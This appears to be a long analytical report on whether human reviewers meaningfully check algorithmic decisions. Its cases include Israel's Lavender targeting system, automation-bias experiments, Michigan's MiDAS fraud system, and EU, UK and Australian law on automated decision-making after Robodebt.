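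B.'s complaint is good evidence that the review of civilian harm could affect decisions. When the limit on harm to people around a target was low, officers had to call off strikes they wanted to carry out, even though the same officers merely rubber-stamped the target's identity.

How well the limit protected civilians depended on the estimate of how many people were inside. According to the officers, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the proportion of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house that had ten residents before the war was counted as holding five. To save time, nobody watched the house to check the estimate.

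The method can undercount the people in a targeted house even when its data are accurate. Suppose a street has ten houses with ten people each, and five families flee while five stay. The software assumes five people in every house, which is correct on average. But officers bomb a house when the target is at home, so they choose from the five houses that are still full. Under a limit of five civilian deaths, they could therefore approve a strike on a house with ten people in it. The error grows when displaced relatives move in, and one officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

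In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that fits this part of the account. It was in the source code of the military's public evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave each one a population figure consistent with a ten-year-old census, along with information about people's movements and the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

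Hours could pass between the alert and the strike. In one case, the target was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force struck at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. The officers said that, for junior targets, the military also stopped checking whom a strike had killed. It therefore gave up the most direct way to find out that Lavender had marked the wrong man, or that the estimate of civilian deaths had been too low.

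The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior targets took place only in the first week or two. Others said automatic approval began about two weeks into the war, and that the list expanded further after Israeli brigades entered Gaza. Their accounts may differ because they worked in different units. By April 2024, according to Abraham's sources, the military had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers for attacks on homes.

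### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account on the day it appeared. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the IDF's statement that it does not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". The IDF (2024) published a longer description of its procedures in June 2024 and last updated the description on 19 October 2026.

Under these procedures, a trained intelligence analyst must identify every target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, taking legal and humanitarian considerations into account. Before each strike, the military must take feasible precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The rules do not permit it to judge whole categories of targets at once.

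The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack, and that analysts cannot rely solely on a person's presence in the database. By this account, an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander would all have to miss a wrong name before it led to a strike.

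The IDF also argues that such tools reduce mistakes by putting relevant information in front of the analyst. That is plausible if the analyst reads it. But the IDF's description contains no figures on how long analysts examine a suggestion, how many suggestions they reject or how often they are wrong, so it does not show whether the safeguards worked.

### Whether both accounts can be true

Much of the disagreement would disappear if the IDF is describing its rules and the officers are describing what happened under pressure in the first weeks of the war. A written procedure can require an independent examination while a unit's own protocol reduces it to listening for a man's voice. The IDF's claim that a human identified every target and B.'s claim that he added nothing could then both be true.

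The dispute over whether Lavender is a database or a list also matters less than it seems to, because a database that rates almost everyone in Gaza yields a list of targets as soon as somebody selects everyone above a certain rating. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre said in his lecture that his team ranked the results and determined the threshold. He also insisted, as the IDF does, that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

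Other claims are harder to reconcile.

| Question | Officers | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Could a rating be enough to identify a junior target? | Yes, if the person was male | No, an analyst had to examine other evidence |
| Who authorised strikes? | One intelligence source said he had authorised hundreds | Operational commanders, never intelligence analysts |
| How did officers weigh civilian deaths? | A fixed limit for all junior targets | An individual assessment for each strike |
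| Did a list of 37,000 people exist? | Yes | No |

The answers to the first and third questions depend partly on whether senior commanders approved what the officers described. Abraham's sources said the army authorised the sweeping use of Lavender after the sample check. If so, the practice was official policy and the IDF's account of that period is wrong. If instead a few units took shortcuts, the IDF could have described its rules accurately even though those units didn't follow them.

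The IDF's broadest denial, its April 2024 claim that it did not use AI to identify operatives, is also its least convincing. It is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which one of the IDF's own commanders described using machine learning to find "new terrorists" and said the military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. He did not mention Lavender by name, though, and the lecture is not evidence of how officers worked after October 2023.

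### What other newsrooms and organisations found

According to The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post that AI tools do not make decisions autonomously. The official said the tools suggest the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, and an intelligence analyst vets each suggestion before it enters a "target bank". This resembles the IDF's description, but it concerns places rather than people. The Gospel, the best known of these tools, marks buildings, while Lavender marks people, so careful vetting of the Gospel's output would not prove that officers vetted Lavender's.

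By contrast, The Conversation says a 2023 +972 report described The Gospel as generating targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer quoted in that report called the system "a mass assassination factory". This fits what B. said about the demand for targets, but it comes from another anonymous source in the same magazine that published the Lavender article.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF used a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm other technical details about it. The organization worked from public statements, news reports, interviews and the data on the evacuation website, without access to Lavender. It could not document when or where the military had used these tools, or how far officers had combined them with other intelligence. It concluded that the tools are not autonomous weapons, because a human makes and carries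 out the decision to attack.

Outsiders cannot tell from the total number of strikes how long each review took. According to Ben Daniel, the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, or one every three and a half minutes, but many teams can work at once. If 100 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had more than five hours per target. To tell whether the pace ruled out careful review, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed targets and how many targets were left over from before the war.

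In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presented more testimony, drawn from interviews over three years with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One officer recalled hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was going about its normal life, with a television playing or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) quotes another describing "mass killing on an industrial scale".

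The film's twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than the 2024 article's six, but the film does not independently confirm the article. Abraham worked on both, and he had already published some of the film's testimony in earlier reports, so the two groups of witnesses may overlap. The case of the man who heard the crying baby also differs from B.'s, because more time or better data would not have changed his decision. He had detailed information about who was in the house, and he approved the strike because, as he put it, "the objective is to destroy".

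The day after the film's premiere, the IDF said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were, whether they had served in the military or what they had done there. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* notes that almost no one had seen the film when Israel condemned it. On 1 October the IDF issued a detailed rebuttal, denying that it had let AI select targets, approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or ignored the results of its strikes, according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The IDF also argued that the film relied on uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence personnel who misrepresented how the IDF approves strikes, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026).

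B., whom Abraham describes as a senior officer, was talking about his own work. An officer who did the identity check himself is the best witness to how long it took and what it involved. The objection about rank is reasonable for some other claims, because a junior officer may not know what a commander or a military lawyer considered later, or why the government chose a strategy.

+972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* mentions an internal Israeli intelligence database which indicated that 83 percent of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. This figure covers deaths from every kind of attack and includes relatives and neighbours killed alongside a correctly identified militant, so it does not show how often officers approved the wrong man.

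Abraham and Human Rights Watch did not have the IDF's targeting records, which could show how long officers spent on each name, how many names they rejected and who gave the final approval. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems. In the autumn of 2026, the two sides were still arguing about whether the witnesses were credible.

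### The legal duty to verify a target

The laws of war allow an army to attack members of an enemy armed group, and neither the officers nor the IDF dispute this. The same laws also require attackers to distinguish these people from civilians and to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian, and to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Human Rights Watch notes that the duties of distinction and precaution are also part of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed.

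Neither duty prohibits software that suggests targets, and neither sets a minimum time for checking them. A few seconds might be enough to confirm that a man is firing a rocket. But the law requires the attacker to take the practicable steps to find out who the target is, and a person's sex is almost no evidence of whether he belongs to an armed group.

Human Rights Watch concluded that if Israeli forces acted on Lavender's ratings without sufficient scrutiny, as the officers reported, and civilians were harmed as a result, the attacks violated the laws of war and could amount to war crimes. It also argued that a suspicion rating reverses the legal presumption that people are civilians until there is evidence otherwise, because it makes them suspects based on their contacts and habits. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate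 Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis with a stronger conclusion, that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The conditional conclusion is easier to defend, because using a rating to prompt a thorough investigation is very different from using it in place of one.

The argument that more review than reported was not "feasible" is weak for a junior militant asleep at home, though it would be strong for a target who was about to attack. The IDF was fighting an enemy with tens of thousands of members who hid among civilians, and it could not investigate each of them as it had once investigated a few dozen commanders. But officers put junior militants into a tracking system and waited for them to return home, sometimes with hours to spare before the strike, and nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that a man would have escaped for good if an analyst had first read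 his file.

The system's average accuracy does not satisfy the duty to verify either, because a 90 percent success rate describes the whole list and the duty applies to each person the military is about to attack. One officer summarised the protocol by saying that even if you do not know the machine is right, "you know that statistically it's fine". Robodebt officials made a similar mistake when they treated a person's average income as proof of what they had earned in a particular fortnight. The list may have included some men whose files showed overwhelming evidence and others who had merely inherited a militant's old phone, and an officer could have told many of them apart by looking at their files.

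David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions because the Israeli military had not given outsiders access to its systems. If things were going wrong, he told The National (2024), it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. The officers' testimony supports him on this point, since people chose the threshold, the limit on civilian deaths and the instruction to check only a target's sex.

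Ben Daniel objects that even if the approval of each strike looks lawful, it reveals little about the total harm, because the law applies to attacks one at a time. He is right that thousands of separately approved strikes can destroy a society, and a better identity check would not have prevented that if the permitted number of civilian deaths had stayed at 15 or 20. But individual review still matters to the man whom Lavender confused with his brother, because his only protection was an officer with the time, evidence and instructions to check his identity.

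## Whether reviewers catch errors when they have the time and power to do so

Reviewers in the five cases lacked several things at once, so the cases cannot show how well they would have caught errors with more time or a real power to override. Experiments come closer to showing this, because researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, leave them free to reject it and count how often they do. Their main weakness is that few use people who review decisions for a living, and the participants usually have little to lose.

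### Following all advice or only advice that fits a stereotype

In 2023 the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers, with a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had.

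The researchers tested for automation bias and for what they call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 wrong warnings, half of them about applicants from an ethnic minority. One reviewer follows 40 warnings in each half. The other follows 48 about minority applicants and 32 about everyone else. Both override 20 warnings, but the second reviewer's mistakes affect minority applicants more often than others.

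In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert. The second, with 904, had the same result but also showed selective adherence, meaning that participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a person.

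The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair and found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the affair. Some participants may also have guessed what a question about a minority teacher was testing.

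The finding on automation bias is narrow because the experiments compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert. A participant who accepted bad advice equally from both would show no automation bias. Participants also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, whereas a Dutch benefits caseworker had to look for it.

### Professionals who knew that the AI could discriminate

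The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that they knew might discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

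The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance and decided how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

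Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. A third of them decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. Those with advice saw how the model had graded each characteristic. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

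The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the model gave the first applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Although the professionals rejected the machine's advice almost half the time, discriminatory advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they favoured men instead. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians, while the fair model did not remove their existing bias by nationality.

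Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low compliance as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model. Their own preferences also affected their choices, but no more strongly with AI advice than without it, so the experiment does not show people using the machine as cover for their prejudices. Someone who prefers German applicants will agree more often with a model that also prefers them, even if the model has no influence on that person.

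The experiment has two limits. Everyone who used the generic model received the warning and the explanation, so the results cannot show whether people without them would have done worse. Participants could also expect to lose money by resisting the discriminatory advice, because the generic models were about 91 to 92 percent accurate on the applicants and the fair ones 84.5 percent.

Reviewers in a real office face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right, so they could not judge the AI or themselves. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone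 is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a randomly correct or incorrect recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

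People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer on its advice. Their predicted rate was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Switching after AI advice also varied with skill at the task, from more than 25 percent among participants who got every practice question wrong to 18 percent among those with perfect practice scores.

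Much of the switching may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer, though. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice questions right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, and a person who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent.

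Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the predicted rates of accepting its recommendation were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets made these errors even though they were attentive, had a clear picture and were free to ignore the AI.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The analysis is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials included it. The advice was right half the time, at random, so it should have contradicted the cadets in only about 262 of these trials, but the analysis contains 516. It therefore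 seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet kept it, and to count these as rejections.

The difference between cadets and the public is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped. But they did not randomly assign anyone to that training, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male, compared with 72 percent for the cadets.

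The experiment varied one feature at random, the description of the adviser. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. The comparable members of the public barely reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to the evidence. In the experiment, though, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so although the cadets responded sensibly to the description, it would not have helped them find errors.

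Neither study can establish what happened with Lavender in Gaza, because Kahn and colleagues distinguish an individual's automation bias from a procedure that instructs personnel to over-trust an algorithm.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

Call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the score's inputs because of a fault and displayed wrong scores. This made it possible to test whether workers caught errors when making real decisions.

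*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the displayed scores with those the workers should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could read the allegation and the family's records and judge the case without the score.

The errors were not randomly assigned, so the reports with wrong scores may have differed from the others in other ways. The finding also describes a tendency across many calls, and workers did not necessarily notice every error. It is still the most encouraging result here, and it comes from officials doing their own jobs.

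### Michigan's MiDAS: 85 percent and 44 percent

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by unemployment claimants and impose penalties. The system decided some cases by itself and referred others to staff. The state later re-examined both groups, so MiDAS is one of the few cases with official reversal rates for decisions made with and without human involvement.

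The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for the 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| | Resolved by computer | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings re-examined | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

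Accounts of MiDAS often give an error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats the figure, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, and describes a later $20 million settlement.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The mistake in those cases was the fraud accusation and its penalty.

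The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the figures do not show that investigators halved the error rate. The agency does not explain why the computer referred some cases and not others. If it referred those in which the claimant had replied with an explanation, for instance, investigators would have started with better information. The figures also leave out 4,955 cases that went to appeal, which may have come disproportionately from one group. The agency was also reviewing its own work, and its reviewers may have been slower to overturn a colleague's decision than one made by a computer program the agency had already stopped using for these decisions.

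The figures also include only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so they omit claimants whom investigators cleared, and with them any errors the investigators caught. If 85 of every 100 referred cases were unfounded, as in the automated group, investigators would have had to dismiss about 73 of those 85 cases and none of the 15 sound ones to bring the unfounded share down to 44 percent. They would have caught 86 percent of the errors, and the computer would have had to refer about 84,000 cases to leave 22,589 findings.

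At the other extreme, the computer may have referred stronger cases, of which 44 percent were unfounded, and the investigators may have confirmed them all, catching no errors. The reversal rate is the same in both scenarios, so nobody can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how many cases the investigators dismissed.

The figures do establish that thousands of unsound accusations stood despite staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and used the result as evidence that they had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits.

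This is close to the method behind Robodebt, and it had the same flaw. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers were often reluctant to supply one, so some of the people whose findings were reversed may have been working.

Without the findings based on averaging, the interim reversal rate would have been about 20 percent instead of 47.5 percent. Another 15 percent of the reversals came from new information the agency got by contacting the claimant. A rule against averaging and a phone call to the claimant would probably have helped Michigan's investigators avoid more errors than extra time with the same file.

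### Which changes to a reviewer's position have measured effects

The best-supported change is to give reviewers a way to check the case themselves. The hotline workers could do this, and they were more likely to depart from the tool's output when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The discriminatory model influenced the professionals in Italy and Germany even though they had both an explanation and a warning.

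Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which social accountability, or expecting to have to justify a decision to others, reduced automation bias. The effect presumably depends on who asks for the justification. A caseworker who must explain every accepted recommendation to an auditor has a reason to check it. But if a manager discourages overrides, the interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that many professionals would comply.

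The evidence on time is indirect, because none of the experiments described here gave one group of officials 20 seconds and another group 20 minutes with the same files. The earlier studies suggest that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on a machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on the AI's advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined tighter time limits with a more obscured aircraft, so the difference cannot be attributed to time alone. More time should help a reviewer who has something to check, but how much it helps on its own is unknown.

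More accurate software can make reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Uber's test operators showed the same effect outside the laboratory. An organisation therefore cannot test its reviewers once and rely on the result. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, warns that people may rely on a tool more or less once its rate of false alarms changes, so an effect measured before a software update may not hold afterwards.

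## What the law counts as human involvement

Giving reviewers the means to check a case costs money, and an organisation has less reason to spend it if a signature is enough to comply with the law. Several legal protections against automated decisions apply only when no person took part. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications. If the refusals count as fully automated, the applicants may be entitled to an explanation of how the software works and a review by a person. The lender then hires a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal, which takes ten seconds. If this counts as human involvement, all 1,000 applicants lose those rights after less than three hours of clerical work.

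### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The three exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, decisions based on the person's explicit consent, and decisions authorised by EU or national law that provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

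A human can therefore enter the process before or after the decision. A reviewer who takes part beforehand can put the decision outside Article 22 altogether, while review afterwards is a remedy for people whom the article still covers. An organisation that assigns a reviewer beforehand may not have to offer one later, so a person whose case was poorly checked before the decision can be left without a better review afterwards.

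*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an explainer from the Spanish data protection regulator (AEPD), quotes the EU regulators' joint guidelines on Article 22, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer's profiles without influencing the result, but not if they treat the output as a recommendation and weigh other factors.

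The guidelines cover two of the five conditions for the capacity to intervene, authority and information, but do not mention time, attention or backing. A regulator could argue that nobody can consider all the relevant data in ten seconds, but the lender could reply that its clerk has the whole file on screen and full power to change the result. The guidelines are only the regulators' interpretation of Article 22, and courts can disagree with it.

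### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

This meant that nobody had to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and a lender generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), resolved this problem in December 2023 by treating the score itself as the decision.

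The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan, which SCHUFA did automatically. They based their finding on effects on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role", SCHUFA made an automated decision by producing it, whatever the bank's staff did next.

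The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, organisations could get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it. They described the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

Under the ruling, national law may still authorise credit scoring with suitable safeguards. The CJEU set no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A refusal rate of 98 percent for low scores would presumably count as "almost all cases", while 60 percent presumably would not.

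Like a low override rate, a refusal rate does not show whether a clerk copies the score or reads every file and agrees with it. This matters less under the court's reasoning, because a score that nearly always determines the outcome counts as a decision even if the clerk is careful.

The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to loosen Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states no longer includes the change. As of July 2026, the wider package of GDPR amendments still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

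### Newer tests in the UK, the Netherlands and the EU

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, meaning the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability or health. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

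The Act relaxes the rest of the rule. Unless a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, an organisation may fully automate it, provided it informs the person, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. A company with a token reviewer fails the test for human involvement more clearly than under the GDPR's wording, but the consequences of failing are less serious.

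The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, looks more closely at reviewers' working conditions than the European guidelines do. Its guidance on meaningful human intervention covers the reviewers, the software they use, the process and the organisation's governance. It treats time pressure and unclear screens as obstacles to meaningful review, neither of which the European guidelines mention. The guidance is advice on complying with the GDPR and does not create new rights.

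The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not the final decision is automated. These include systems that authorities use to decide who may receive public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must enable people to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

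Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The experiments give limited reason to rely on this awareness. Gaudeul and colleagues warned professionals that an AI might lead them to discriminate, and the AI's advice still changed whom they chose.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act excludes purely military systems, so it would not cover a tool like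 Lavender, whose use falls under the laws of war.

### How Australian law treats a computer's decision

Australian social security law makes an official legally responsible for what the computer decides. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the secretary of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. Parliament added the section in 2001.

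The consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) identifies 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some include safeguards, while others only grant the power.

The Federal Court case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows why such provisions are useful. A man had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so the tax office could still demand the interest. Section 6A makes it harder for a welfare agency to deny that its computer's output is a decision, and it gives the recipient a decision to appeal.

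The secretary is responsible for the decision with or without a token reviewer, so adding one does not take away a recipient's right to appeal. But section 6A does not make the decision correct, so it could not make Robodebt's averaged debts lawful.

The consultation paper describes several ways for a person and a computer to share the work. In the least automated, the program only retrieves data for an official to consider. In another, it recommends a decision and the official signs it after doing "no significant analysis of the data". Australian courts generally reserve the word "decision" for the final, operative step, so rules that cover only automated decisions could miss a recommendation that an official always signs. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA case. The Attorney-General's Department suggests that automation that affects the outcome significantly enough might need the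 same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 by late 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme said the government "should consider" a consistent legal framework for automation (Recommendation 17.1) and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2). Read literally, these recommendations would allow the government to comply without passing a law.

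In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. On recommendation 17.1, it committed itself to developing a comprehensive framework. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that on 17.2 it promised only to consider creating or expanding a body.

Public consultation on the framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Seven months after it closed, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, still described the department as "considering the development" of a framework. iTnews reported that in July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead that development, although the 2024 consultation paper had already said the Attorney-General's Department was leading it.

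Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes mandatory human oversight, a power to override high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site, lists no stage after the day of introduction.

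Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own safeguards. The page also cites findings that at least 23 agencies used automated decisions but only four explicitly said so on their websites, as recommendation 17.1 had asked.

A related 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, to describe the personal information that computer programs use in decisions with significant effects. This duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. Recommendation 17.1 proposed giving independent experts access to the business rules and algorithms, but the amendment does not do this.

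More than three years after the Commission reported, the general framework did not exist. The auditing body was waiting for it, because the government had said that work on the framework would inform its response to recommendation 17.2. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reported that the Senate had voted for an aged-care override, but the vote had not changed the law.

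### Applying the tests to Robodebt, the Dutch checks and aged care

European law never applied to the two Australian systems, but its tests are useful for comparing the reviewers' roles.

| Case | Likely result under Article 22 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's online stage | Solely automated where no officer handled the case | Whether an exception would have allowed it |
| Dutch manual checks | Final decision by a person | Whether the model's selection was a separate automated decision |
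| Aged-care delegate | Probably solely automated as far as the funding level is concerned | Whether the assessor's work counts as involvement in the decision |

Robodebt's online stage is the easiest to classify. For most debts, software chose the case, calculated the amount and sent the notice. A demand for repayment clearly has legal effects. Recipients entered or confirmed figures, but the guidelines concern someone who oversees the decision for the organisation.

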